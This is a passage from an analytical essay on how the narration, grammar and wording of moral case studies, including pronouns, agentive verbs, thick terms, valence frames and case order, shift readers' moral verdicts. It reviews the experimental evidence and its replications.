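Hurwitz's example of tone is a case titled "AIDS and a Duty to Protect". Mr. B, who is 28, learns that he has HIV. He tells Dr. T that he is bisexual and engaged, and he refuses to tell his fiancée because it would ruin his marriage plans. The final question is whether the doctor should inform her or maintain confidentiality. Because the author reports all this impersonally, Hurwitz notes, we don't learn how Mr. B took the news or what he is afraid of. We also don't learn whether Dr. T could give him time and then talk to him again, which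 might make the choice unnecessary. The case is reduced to a conflict between two duties, and its title suggests that the duty to protect the fiancée should prevail.

Giving the patient a voice doesn't make a case neutral, though. Hurwitz also discusses Mrs. B, a widow of 84 with diabetes, high blood pressure and depression, whose two sons are in and out of prison. Her doctor confidently explains the evidence for treating her abnormal test results. She says, "Jack's dead, and the boys have gone", and the case stops there. Most readers will conclude, without the authors having to argue for it, that the doctor should attend to her loneliness. But her blood pressure was 180/96, and if the story had continued for a year and ended with a stroke, the doctor's advice would look much wiser.

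### Whether case studies mislead about reality

*Do case studies mislead about the nature of reality?* (Pattison, Dickenson and colleagues, 1999) argues that people who write and use case studies are often not aware enough of how literary these studies are, and may confuse fiction with reality. It proposes some critical questions to ask when constructing or using a case.

Roger Higgs, a London general practitioner, replied in the same issue of the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. In *Do studies of the nature of cases mislead about the reality of cases?*, he objected that they had not discussed any actual cases. He then described a patient's chest pain in three styles. The stark medical style begins, "JR was a 54-year-old male, presenting to the doctor with chest pain". In the fictionalised style, John R is very anxious because his father died at about that age. In the personal style, a doctor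 tells a discussion group about a patient from yesterday's clinic who "made me feel anxious too".

Higgs thought the charge of literary artifice applied only to the fictionalised style. The stark style diminishes the patient, but he believed nobody who thinks for more than a second would be deceived by it. In the personal style, doctors usually present a case because they are still unsure whether they did the right thing.

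Higgs also had a practical reason for fiction, since it protects patients' confidentiality. In the journal's case conferences, authors used to transfer a real case to a different real family. Higgs once wrote anonymously, without making this change, about a patient and friend who was dying of breast cancer and wanted him to end her life. He mentioned the sweaters she had knitted for him. A specialist adviser to the journal insisted the case was pure fiction, saying that nobody writes up medical cases like that.

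The anecdote supports Pattison and colleagues more than Higgs admits. The adviser judged from the style whether the events were real, and he was wrong. He might well have believed a colder account that left out more. Mr. B's case also counts against Higgs's confidence in the stark style, because readers can know something is missing without noticing what it is.

Higgs is more convincing when he argues that people get closer to reality by discussing a case, however its author wrote it. When one commentator picked out the sweaters, Higgs learned things he had not understood, such as that doctors often discuss euthanasia with patients who are old friends. In another case, a man had preferred death to losing his leg. His relatives debated with a stand-in for the surgeon in front of about a hundred medical students. The relatives arrived angry, but by the end they were close to understanding why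 the surgeon had acted as he did.

But these discussions worked partly because someone present knew more than the text contained. The doctor in the group can answer a question about what the patient said next. Someone reading a vignette alone can only think about what might be missing, which reduced bias in students who had read one side of a lawsuit but couldn't give them the missing facts.

### "You" or "John"

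Experimenters can isolate one of the narrator's choices by changing only the grammatical person. In *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions*, Nadelhoffer and Feltz (2008) gave undergraduates the trolley case with the switch. Some read that "you" were standing next to the switch, and others read that "John" was. In the first group, 65 per cent said that throwing the switch was permissible, compared with 90 per cent in the second. Nadelhoffer and Feltz concluded that people hold themselves and others to different moral standards in the same situation.

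Some philosophers reply to such findings that their own training makes their moral intuitions more reliable. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, tested this by giving the same case to professional philosophers. They also asked students and philosophers about Jim, a traveller in South America. A captain is about to have twenty captives shot, but offers to free the rest if Jim kills one himself. The question was whether he was morally obliged to do it. These are the shares who answered yes:

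| Case and question | Who answered | "You" version | "John" or "Jim" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch: is it permissible? | Undergraduates (Nadelhoffer and Feltz) | 65% | 90% |
| Switch: is it permissible? | 49 philosophers | 89% | 64% |
| Jim: is it obligatory? | 40 undergraduates | 19% | 53% |
| Jim: is it obligatory? | 62 philosophers | 36% | 9% |

The philosophers' answers also depended on the pronoun, but in the opposite direction. Tobia and colleagues regard this as a bias because hardly any moral theory permits an act only when you are the one doing it. They say that anyone who defends the answers on the grounds that philosophers might credit themselves with better motives than John must show both that philosophers believe this and that it is true. Readers also know something about their own nerve and judgment and nothing about John's, which is a good reason to predict that the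 two would behave differently but a weaker reason to think that the act is permissible for only one of them.

However, the effect may not be real. FORRT, a group that catalogues replications, lists one attempt to repeat Nadelhoffer and Feltz's study and records it as a failure. That attempt, published in 2018, was part of a project that repeated 40 studies in experimental philosophy. The teams judged that they had reproduced 31 of the 40, but only one of the four that changed a task's context or presentation while keeping its content the same. The average effect in those four, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.22 in the original studies to 0.01 in the repeats.

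The experiments by Tobia and colleagues were also small. Only forty students were divided between the two versions of Jim's case, so a few different answers would have changed the percentages a lot. Opposite effects in philosophers and non-philosophers cannot explain the failed replication by cancelling out, because an ordinary sample contains too few philosophers. The evidence that changing "you" to "John" reliably shifts moral verdicts is therefore weak.

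### A choice that people believe is real

A reader's answer to a question about a vignette affects no one. Some researchers have used virtual reality to make the situation more vivid. Patil and colleagues (2014) presented trolley-style dilemmas both as text and as simulations, and Francis and colleagues (2016) put people on a simulated footbridge. Both teams found that people were more willing to sacrifice one person in the simulation than in the text version. But the participants still knew that nobody would really die. A simulation also adds moving figures, sounds and something to do, so it is hard to tell which of these changed the answers.

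In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018), 208 participants first answered hypothetical dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. Some then had to decide whether to give a mouse an electric shock or let five other mice receive it. The shocks were fake, but the participants didn't know that. Others considered the same choice only hypothetically.

People were twice as likely to refrain from shocking the single mouse when the choice was hypothetical. In a conference poster, the researchers call such refusals deontological, meaning that they follow a moral rule instead of minimising total harm. People's earlier answers about human victims did not predict what they did when the mice seemed real, but *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* reports that those answers did predict some of what people felt and thought about the decision.

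The comparison between hypothetical and apparently real mice is the better evidence about text, because the victims, their numbers and the harm stayed the same. The failed prediction is harder to interpret because, as Colman, Gold and Pulford pointed out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, the experiment had replaced the human victims with mice and the harm with a shock. Someone can consistently refuse to kill one person to save five and still shock one mouse to spare five. That person's responses would differ even if text were a perfect substitute for the situation. Colman and colleagues also noted that they had already compared real and hypothetical trolley problems in studies from 2014 and 2015. In a reply to critics, Bostyn and colleagues (2019) listed three findings behind their conclusion that people react differently to real dilemmas, the first being a difference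 in how often people chose to minimise harm.

The virtual-reality studies and the mouse experiment both suggest that people who only read about a dilemma are more reluctant to harm one victim for the sake of several. This may be because readers can more easily forget the five who will suffer if nobody acts. That would fit the finding by Kusev and colleagues that more people chose to save the five when the text spelled out what would happen to them, though that experiment also changed the question.

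If this is right, a vignette is a poor guide to how often people would act in the situation it describes. Their written verdicts could still be correct, because Bostyn and colleagues measured what people did, and someone may press a button despite thinking it wrong, or fail to press it for lack of nerve. To find out whether facing the mice changes the verdict itself, a researcher would have to ask people in front of the mice which choice they thought was right, and compare their answers with those of people who had only read about the mice.

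## Words and grammar that assign blame

Changing "you" to "John" has little reliable effect on verdicts, but a writer can also shift blame with a single noun or verb, or by changing which person a sentence is about. Two sentences in the expense example state who did what: "Tom had charged for two dinners he never bought" and "Ruth reported the claim to the finance office." Here are four ways of rewriting each:

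| Device | Tom's sentence | Ruth's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A word that judges | Tom had swindled the company over two dinners. | Ruth betrayed Tom to the finance office. |
| No agent | Two dinners he never bought had got into Tom's claim. | The claim reached the finance office. |
| The other party as subject | The company had received a charge from Tom for two dinners he never bought. | Tom was reported to the finance office by Ruth. |
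| A verb that casts doubt | Ruth alleges that Tom charged for two dinners he never bought. | Ruth states that she reported the claim to the finance office. |

### Thick terms

"Betrayed" is a thick term, a word people use to both describe and judge an act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives "murder" and "courageous" as other examples, and contrasts them with thin terms such as "wrong", which contain a judgment and hardly any description. A bad act is selfish, for instance, only if the person put herself before others to some degree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains.

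A thick term usually implies only that an act was bad in some respect. A reader who accepts that Ruth betrayed Tom can still think she was right to do it, because her duty to the company mattered more. It is much harder to accept that an act was murder and still think it was right.

Philosophers disagree about whether a writer could keep the description in such a word and drop the judgment. Bernard Williams thought the two can't be separated. Julius Kovesi had argued in the 1960s that people form a notion like murder for a moral purpose, and that someone who didn't understand that purpose couldn't tell which new cases count as murder. R. M. Hare and Simon Blackburn thought the description and the judgment can be separated.

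Philosophers who separate the description in a thick term from the judgment disagree about how the term conveys the judgment. One view is that the judgment is part of the word's meaning, as "unmarried" is part of the meaning of "bachelor". The other is that listeners infer it, as they infer from "I ate some of the cookies" that the speaker left a few. Pekka Väyrynen has defended a version of this second view. If it is right, a writer could use a thick term and then withdraw the judgment, just as the speaker can add "in fact, I ate them all" without self-contradiction.

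Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, tested whether people accept such withdrawals. In one sentence, a speaker called Amy's behaviour rude and then denied saying anything negative about it. In others, the speaker withdrew part of a word's plain meaning, for example by calling something a couch and denying that she meant it was furniture. In still others, she withdrew something that listeners merely infer. The 779 people in the analysis rated whether the speaker contradicted herself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes).

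| What the speaker withdrew | Average rating |
|---|---|
| An inference that depends on the situation | 2.70 |
| An inference that people usually draw | 3.04 |
| The judgment in a positive thick term, about behaviour | 5.98 |
| The judgment in a negative thick term, about behaviour | 7.29 |
| Part of a word's plain meaning | 7.33 |

Using a negative term and then withdrawing the judgment it carries sounded about as contradictory as calling something a couch and denying that it is furniture. Of the twelve thick terms, "cruel" had the highest contradiction rating (8.05 for behaviour) and "honest" the lowest (5.12). The researchers had predicted a difference between positive and negative terms, although no philosophical account of thick terms had. One possible explanation is that people can easily imagine someone being too honest, but not cruelty being good. However, the difference also appeared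 when the words described a person's whole character, where such exceptions should be harder to find. Another possibility is that people dislike speakers who insult someone and then deny it, and express this dislike by calling them inconsistent.

The experiment counts against the view that listeners infer the judgment in the ordinary way. It doesn't show whether Williams is right or the philosophers who think the judgment is part of the word's meaning, because both would expect high ratings. It also doesn't rule out other accounts, such as the view that a speaker who uses the word takes the judgment for granted. In practice, a case writer can't make "Ruth betrayed Tom" neutral by adding "this is not meant as a criticism" after it.

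### People who break things and things that break

A writer can shift blame without using thick terms. The same event can be described with an agentive sentence, "Tom broke the cup", whose subject is the person who caused the change, or with a non-agentive one, "the cup broke". This differs from the choice between active and passive verbs, since the passive "the cup was broken" still implies that somebody broke it.

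In *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) gave Stanford students one of two accounts of a restaurant fire. In the agentive account, Mrs. Smith stood up after dinner and "flopped her napkin on the centerpiece candle". She ignited the napkin, toppled the candle and overturned the table. In the other account, her napkin flopped on the candle, the napkin ignited, the candle toppled and the table overturned. The students rated how much she was to blame and decided how much of the $1,500 damage she should pay for.

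In a second experiment, other students also learned that an independent panel had rated her blame as 1, 4 or 7, on a scale that ended at 8. They decided only on the payment.

The third experiment used an event that nearly everyone in it had heard of. At the 2004 Super Bowl, Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast on live television at the end of a song. Some participants read that he "unfastened a snap and tore part of the bodice", and others that "a snap unfastened and part of the bodice tore". About a third only read the text. The rest also watched a six-second video of the incident, either before or after reading. The results were:

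| Participants | Measure | Agentive | Non-agentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 236 students, restaurant fire | Blame, from 1 to 7 | 4.83 | 4.01 |
| 236 students, restaurant fire | Payment | $935 | $689 |
| 179 students, fire with panel's rating | Payment | $731 | $578 |
| 589 people online, Super Bowl | Share of blame given to Timberlake | 38.8% | 30.5% |
| 589 people online, Super Bowl | Fine for Timberlake | $88,818 | $57,989 |

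Raising the panel's rating from 1 to 7, which meant Mrs. Smith was almost completely to blame, increased the average payment by about $549. Changing the grammar increased it by $153, more than a quarter as much. The fines for Timberlake are harder to interpret because the question mentioned that a court had dismissed the real fine, and 57 per cent of all the answers about fines were zero.

Watching the video, whether before or after reading, did not detectably weaken the effect. This matters because readers with only the text may take "the table overturned" to mean that Mrs. Smith barely touched it, and so imagine a different accident. People who watched the video had less to imagine. But six seconds of film may not show whether Timberlake meant to tear the costume, and "tore" suggests more strongly that he did. Fausey and Boroditsky acknowledge that such wordings often give readers different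 information, because readers may ask themselves why the writer chose one over the other.

Attempts to repeat the study support the effect in English, but they cover a narrow range of cases. *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) reproduced the original results of both restaurant experiments with American adults. Among Croatian students, the wording had a smaller effect on blame and no detectable effect on payment, so FORRT records the replication as mixed. *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'*, a conference poster by Sudo, Durant and colleagues (2019), reports that American undergraduates' judgments of blame and payment depended on the wording, and separately on the race of the person who caused the accident.

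Most of this evidence comes from a single story about a napkin. In a master's thesis from Zagreb, *Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje nakon slučajnih događaja*, Posavec (2023) tested thirteen other accidents on 462 Croatian speakers. The wording affected blame in four of them and punishment in none. Because these tests were in Croatian, they don't show whether the English effect would extend to other accidents, but they make it risky to assume that it would extend to every case in a collection.

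Languages also differ in which wording is normal. Posavec describes a police interview that the linguist Filipović analysed, in which a Spanish-speaking suspect said he had accidentally dropped a woman while carrying her on the stairs. He used "se me cayó", roughly "to me it happened that she fell". The interpreter translated this as "I dropped her", which is ordinary English for an accident, and the officer took it as an admission of guilt.

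Fausey and Boroditsky also examined real verdicts in the records of 197,745 trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Courts convicted in 76 per cent of cases whose records contained "broke it" and in 70 per cent of those with "it broke". The figures were 77 per cent for "burned it" and 57 per cent for "it burned". The researchers warn that people may simply have used more agentive language about guilty defendants, and whoever wrote the record may already have known the verdict. An experiment in *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* supports this caution. People who watched an event and thought its outcome was intentional were more likely to describe it with agentive verbs. A writer's verbs can therefore reflect a judgment the writer has already made and pass it on to the reader.

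### The victim or the perpetrator as subject

A writer who names both people still has to choose which one to make the subject of most sentences. Earlier experiments suggested that this choice affects readers' judgments. In one, people who read a passive sentence such as "X was assaulted by Y" saw the victim as more responsible for causing the event. In another, people making snap judgments attributed more intention to whoever was the grammatical subject, even when the verb implied hardly any.

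In *When and Why We See Victims as Responsible*, Niemi and Young (2016) tested the effect with longer texts. They gave 343 people four short accounts of sexual assault in which either the victim or the perpetrator was the subject of about three-quarters of the sentences. In one account, Dan, a modelling agent, approaches Lisa, a sales clerk. She tells him she doesn't want sex, he keeps asking, and she becomes frightened. Where one version has "Lisa accompanies him to his studio" and "She ends up engaging in sexual relations with him", the other has "Dan takes her to his studio" and "He ends up engaging in sexual relations with her".

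Readers of the texts about perpetrators held the victims less responsible and gave them a smaller share of the blame. They also wrote fewer suggestions about what the victims could have done differently, and were more likely to think the perpetrators had used force. The change in blame was small, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 6.1 percentage points. The change in perceived force was the largest of the four.

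Readers who cared more about loyalty, obedience to authority and purity blamed victims more, and these values predicted blame about twice as strongly as the wording did. Values and wording predicted perceived force about equally strongly. Niemi and Young found the link between values and attitudes to victims in all four of their studies, but they manipulated the wording in only one.

That manipulation changed more than the subject. "Accompanies" suggests Lisa went willingly, while "takes" suggests Dan was in control. One text has "eventually, starts to get scared" and the other has "scaring her", which makes Dan the cause of her fear. A reader who finds more force in the second text is responding partly to what it says about Dan. The experiment shows that a writer can move blame by rewriting a case around one person, but the effect of grammar alone is probably smaller.

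In a newspaper article, *Who Blames the Victim?*, Niemi and Young (2016) drew on the result to recommend asking "Why did he think he had license to rape?" instead of saying "Imagine what she must be going through". The experiment supports this advice only indirectly, because neither version invited readers to imagine what Lisa was going through. Such an invitation could increase sympathy even though it draws attention to the victim.

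### Notes about a patient in pain

Doctors often read another doctor's notes about a patient before they meet the patient. In *Do Words Matter?*, Goddu, O'Conor and colleagues (2018) studied how the wording of such notes affects the next reader. The patient in their vignette has sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, and comes to the emergency department in a painful crisis caused by blocked blood vessels. He needs pain medication and oxygen. More than 400 medical students and residents took part, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Words Matter* (2018). Each read either a neutral or a stigmatising note, answered questions about their attitude to the patient, and chose a dose of pain medication from a list.

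Readers of the stigmatising note had a more negative attitude to him, averaging 20.3 compared with 25.1 after the neutral note. They also chose less aggressive pain treatment, scoring 4.7 compared with 5.3. These figures come from the journal's *Correction to: Do Words Matter?* (2019), because the original abstract contained outdated numbers.

The two notes differed in many small ways. *Beyond Words* points out that the patient arrives "with 10/10 pain" in one and "stating he has 10/10 pain" in the other. The first wording presents the pain as a fact, while the second makes it sound like a claim the doctor doubted. Because the notes differed in several such ways at once, the experiment can't show which differences reduced the treatment.

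A trainee who noticed the doubt might reasonably have taken it as a hint from a colleague who had seen the patient, but couldn't tell whether that colleague had grounds for it or was only prejudiced. *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records* cites a survey of 655 emergency physicians in which those who used the word "sickler" were more likely to have negative attitudes toward patients with sickle cell disease. If a doctor like that writes the first note, later doctors may treat the patient as though several people had independently come to distrust him.

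Unlike real doctors, the trainees could not talk to their patient, who was imaginary. But *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* found stigmatising language in one of every 40 real hospital admission notes, and in one of every 15 for patients with diabetes. The search covered only well-documented words and phrases about diabetes, substance use and chronic pain, so it probably missed some. Notes about Black patients contained such language more often than notes about white patients, so any errors it causes would not average out across a hospital, as random errors partly might.

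### Whether neutral words are neutral

The usual advice is to use neutral words instead. *When Words Shape Care* describes a course that teaches first-year medical students to find biased language in notes and replace it with "neutral" alternatives. This is good advice for labels, because a doctor learns no more about the illness from "sickler" than from "has sickle cell disease."

The advice works less well when only the judgmental word conveys a relevant fact. Suppose a hospital patient complains about a nurse, and that night she ignores his requests for water to punish him. "The nurse cruelly denied him water" contains a verdict. An editor who wants to remove it might write "The patient's fluid intake was below target overnight", which is true and has no thick terms, but omits the nurse and her reason for ignoring him. Readers of the edited sentence would probably blame nobody. They would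 have fewer morally relevant facts to judge by, so the edit also influences the verdict, in the nurse's favor.

A third version would be fairer than either:

> The patient asked for water four times during the night. The nurse heard him each time. She told a colleague that he could wait until he apologised for his complaint.

Most readers would call this cruel, although the writer never does, and a reader who disagreed could argue about specific details in the text. Hare and Blackburn might take it as evidence that description and judgment can be separated after all. Kovesi could reply that the writer needed the notion of cruelty to know which facts to include. A writer without that notion might have recorded the temperature of the room and left out the remark to the colleague.

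Rules about grammar have the same problem. US Forest Service guidelines for analysing the causes of wildfires tell investigators to use active verbs and keep their reports short. According to Posavec, Vesel argues that this makes investigators more likely to blame the people involved and overlook the wider circumstances. By contrast, researchers who analysed newspaper reports of crashes that kill pedestrians and cyclists found that journalists often leave out the driver, or write that a "vehicle" did something, which may make the dead person seem more at fault.

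Whether it is fair to write that someone did something, rather than that it happened, depends on what people already know. If everyone agrees that Tom put the two dinners on his claim, "two dinners had got into the claim" leaves out an agreed fact. But if he might have copied them from an old form by mistake, "Tom had swindled the company" states as fact what the judge is supposed to decide.

Attributing statements to people doesn't always keep a writer neutral either. In the chart notes, "with 10/10 pain" treats the patient's report as true, which is sensible because doctors depend largely on patients to tell them how much something hurts. "Tom states that the company owed him £60" sounds more cautious than "The company owed Tom £60", but if the company's own accounts show the debt, it casts doubt on something nobody disputes and makes Tom look less honest about the money than he was.

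## How equivalent wordings change moral verdicts

"12 per cent false" and "88 per cent accurate" report the same fact about Tom's expense claim, whereas "betrayed" and "alleges" convey information that plainer words would not. Psychologists call such equivalent pairs valence frames, because one wording states an outcome as a gain and the other as the equivalent loss. People show a framing effect if they judge a case differently depending on which wording they read.

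### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman published the best-known example in 1981. The United States expects an unusual disease to kill 600 people, and the reader has to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of people read about lives saved and another group read about deaths. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, give both versions and the result:

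| | Lives saved | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Certain programme | 200 people will be saved | 400 people will die |
| Risky programme | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die |
| Share who chose the certain programme | 72% | 22% |

If the certain programme saves 200 of the 600, the other 400 die, so it is the same programme in both columns. The risky programme is also the same in both. The expected number of survivors gives no reason to prefer either one, because on average the risky programme saves

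> 1/3 × 600 + 2/3 × 0 = 200

people. Someone can reasonably prefer the certain result or the gamble. But if the two texts are equivalent, description invariance requires the same preference after either. The usual explanation, which Sher and McKenzie summarise in *Framing Effects*, is that people avoid risks when they are thinking about gains and accept them when they are thinking about losses.

Wording has a similar effect in the trolley problem. In 1996 the psychologists Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill found that more people agreed with switching the trolley to the side track when the text described this as saving the five workmen than when it described it as killing the one. These two wordings are less closely equivalent than those in the disease problem because they draw attention to different people, but readers of either version knew that five would live and one would die.

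### How large the effect is

McDonald and colleagues wanted to know whether valence frames affect moral judgments in general. They searched three databases, found 3,613 articles and kept 109, which contained 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. An experiment qualified if it described a moral scenario in both positive and negative terms, with the same expected outcome. The scenario had to involve harm to others, fairness, dishonesty, social roles or purity. They excluded experiments that changed the facts, such as the number of workers on a track, and those in which people decided about their own medical treatment. They also excluded experiments that only asked for a choice or preference, although they counted a medical decision on someone else's behalf as a moral judgment.

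These experiments measured judgments in different ways, so the researchers converted every result to Cohen's d:

> d = (average under one wording − average under the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For a yes-or-no question that divides people about evenly, a d of 0.5 means that roughly 60 per cent say yes after one wording and 40 per cent after the other.

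The average effect in experiments that gave each wording to different people was 0.50. That is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish a small study if it finds a large effect. Few of the small studies in the collection had found small effects, and many results were at the threshold of statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues therefore used a standard correction, which adds imaginary studies until the small effects balance the large ones. It added 93 studies and reduced the average to 0.22. On a question that divides people evenly, that means about 55 per cent would choose an answer under one wording and 45 per cent under the other. The correction assumes that the missing studies would have mirrored the published ones, which nobody can check.

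The researchers also compared kinds of experiments, without the correction:

| Comparison | Average d | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Original disease problem / all other scenarios | 0.55 / 0.46 | yes |
| Lives at risk / no lives at risk | 0.51 / 0.43 | no |
| Students / other people | 0.52 / 0.46 | no |
| In person / online | 0.50 / 0.50 | no |

The original disease problem produced a smaller effect in this collection than it did in 1981, when the difference between 72 and 22 per cent amounted to a d of more than 1. It supplied 116 of the effects in the first comparison, and modified versions, with a different number of lives or a different catastrophe, supplied 91 of the remaining 127. That leaves about 36 effects from unrelated scenarios. If we ignore how the researchers weighted the studies, the published averages imply a d of about 0.3 for those 36, before any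 correction for publication bias. So we know much more about how wording affects choices between uncertain rescue programmes than about how it affects verdicts on a lie or a padded expense claim, and the effect on those verdicts may well be smaller.

### Giving both wordings to the same people

Most of the articles in the meta-analysis (86 of 109) gave each wording to a different group. This shows how far the wording moves a group's average, but not how many people it affects. Suppose that 60 per cent of one group approve of a policy after reading "saved", and 40 per cent of another group approve after reading "lost". Perhaps 20 per cent of people would change their answer with the wording, all in the same direction. But the figures would be the same if 30 per cent would change from approval to disapproval and another 10 per cent would change the other way. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares who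 approve after each wording, all we can infer is that

> share of people who would change ≥ |p₁ − p₂|

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that experiments with separate groups can't accurately estimate how much framing affects moral judgments. They tested four types of moral framing effect on the same people and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. In the meta-analysis, the average effect when the same people read both wordings was d = 0.67. Such experiments use a different standard deviation to calculate d than experiments with separate groups do, so this figure doesn't show that the effect is larger when the same people read both wordings.

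In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) had people read both versions of a slightly modified disease problem, one after the other. When the text was about lives saved, 71 per cent chose the certain programme, compared with 55 per cent when it was about deaths. About 20 per cent of people showed a framing effect, but the gap between the versions was only 16 points, so a few others presumably changed in the opposite direction. These figures exclude nearly half of the participants, who failed a fairly difficult comprehension question, so those who remained may have been more careful readers than most.

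Someone who reads both versions can notice the similarity and give the same answer to be consistent, which would hide any effect of the wording. People may also change their answers when the text stays the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) point out in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* that researchers had paid little attention to this instability. An experiment can estimate it by showing some participants the same text twice.

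Comparing cases can also change how people judge them. In *Moral preference reversals*, Sager reports experiments in which people judged two ways of sacrificing one person, either killing directly to save many people or killing indirectly, through some mechanism, to save a few. They rated the direct killing as worse when they judged each act separately, but the indirect killing as worse when they judged the two together. This supports Fisher's doubts about using people's judgments after comparing two descriptions as the standard for judging one alone.

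### Order effects and philosophers

The order in which people read cases can change their judgments even if the wording stays the same. In a 1996 experiment, Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron told people about Nick, who is selling a car. He knows that a third of the cars made in the same year as his break down at 50,000 miles, and his has done 40,000. When Kathy asks which year's cars were defective, he lies, and she buys the car. Nick and Kathy are strangers in one version, acquaintances in another and friends in a third. The lie was rated as worse between friends than between strangers by 88 per cent of people who read about the strangers first, compared with 66 per cent of those who read about the friends first.

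Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, collects this and similar results. In a 2008 trolley study, 94 per cent of people who read the switch case first thought it acceptable to switch the trolley, compared with 78 per cent of those who had already read the footbridge case. Order made no detectable difference to their verdicts on pushing the man. Perhaps people who have just refused to push someone are more likely to notice that switching also kills, whereas approving of the switch doesn't make pushing seem any better.

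An earlier case can reasonably influence how someone judges a later one. Casuists want readers to judge new cases in the light of settled ones, and a reader might learn something about the switch case from the footbridge case. But both groups eventually read the same two cases, so the order of presentation is no reason for their final verdicts to differ. If the footbridge case contains a good reason against switching, people who read it second should want to change their first answer.

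Philosophers might be expected to resist such effects, especially in cases they teach. In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman compared them with other academics and with people outside universities. In one pair of cases, about oxygen, one case described an act and the other an omission. Participants could rate the two as equally good or bad. After reading several trolley-style cases, they also said whether killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect. Demaree-Cotton gives these results:

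| Participants | Act and omission equal: act first / omission first | Killing as a means is worse: side-effect cases first / means cases first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 21% / 37% | 46% / 53% |
| Academics in other fields | 18% / 34% | 51% / 55% (not significant) |
| Philosophers | 17% / 29% | 62% / 46% |
| Ethicists with a PhD | 20% / 29% (not significant) | 59% / 40% (not significant) |

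In the oxygen cases, the order affected philosophers slightly less than the other groups. In another pair, about a vest, ethicists shifted the most, from 38 to 17 per cent. The result in the last column is more troubling, because it concerns a general principle that philosophers have debated for centuries. Whether philosophers endorsed it depended on which cases they had just read, and their answers shifted more than those of non-academics, which moved in the opposite direction.

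A follow-up by Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested wording as well as order. They concluded that even high academic expertise did not seem to reduce either effect for the types of scenario they used. A committee that relies on an ethicist's first reaction to a written case therefore has little reason to expect that training makes the ethicist less susceptible to the wording.

### Whether framing makes moral intuitions unreliable

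The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong uses these findings against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs. He argues that when we ought to know our intuitions are unreliable, we need independent support for them. Framing effects make intuitions unreliable in many circumstances, and we ought to know this, so we can't simply rely on our intuitions in those circumstances. This doesn't imply that the intuitions are false, or that nobody could find an argument for them.

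The verdicts are unreliable because they are inconsistent. If a person would call an act wrong after reading one wording and permissible after reading an equivalent one, at least one of those verdicts is mistaken, even if nobody knows which.

Demaree-Cotton accepts that unreliable intuitions need support, but replies that framing makes intuitions unreliable only if it is likely enough to change them. Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of an unacceptable probability of error was 45 per cent. To estimate the probability that a frame determines a verdict, she subtracts the share of people who give that verdict under one frame from the share who give it under the other. In the experiment about Nick's car, this gives 88 − 66 = 22 per cent, so she infers that the other 78 per cent would have given the same answer in either order. Across the statistically significant effects she collected, an average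 of about 80 per cent of people would keep their verdict. She thinks this makes an intuition reliable enough to be justified until someone gives a reason to doubt it.

She also thinks these studies overstate the problem, because they use strange dilemmas about which people have weak opinions. Research outside ethics suggests that framing has less influence on strongly held attitudes. But she left out the disease problem and Petrinovich and O'Neill's experiment because choosing a course of action differs from judging whether it is right. The distinction is defensible, though she concedes that questions about choices tend to produce larger effects.

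McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, object that she missed many published studies and misused the figures. They say that a difference between groups is not the probability that a randomly chosen person's verdict depends on the frame. They are right, because the two are equal only if nobody changes against the trend, as her calculation assumes. Without that assumption, the figures for Nick's car are compatible with anything from 22 to 46 per cent of people changing their answer.

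Their results don't show a larger effect than hers, though. An average d of 0.50 corresponds to a gap of about 20 percentage points on an evenly divided question, and the corrected 0.22 to about 10. Most of their evidence comes from separate groups, so it can't show how many individuals would change their answers either. The two sides agree fairly well about how far groups move, but disagree about what that implies for individuals and how much unreliability is too much.

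Framing effects alone can't establish Sinnott-Armstrong's 45 per cent error rate for individuals. Someone whose verdict changes with the wording may still be right under one of the wordings. If 20 per cent of people would change their verdict, and each wording is equally common, then at least 10 per cent of verdicts must be wrong. The error rate could be higher, because people who give the same verdict under every wording could be wrong every time. Demaree-Cotton uses "reliable" to mean only that a verdict would stay the same under a different framing.

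A real case may also contain several frames at once. Demaree-Cotton raises this objection herself and says that nobody had tested how the effects combine. If each of three frames had an independent 20 per cent chance of determining a verdict, the chance that none of them did would be 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. This is only an illustration, because the effects may not be independent and some may cancel out, but framing could determine many more verdicts than the figure for a single frame suggests.

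McDonald and colleagues argue that the acceptable probability of error depends on the stakes. A probability that is harmless in a classroom discussion may be unacceptable when a verdict could end a friendship. This seems sensible, but it means that no value of d is enough by itself to refute intuitionism.

### What a choice of wording tells the reader

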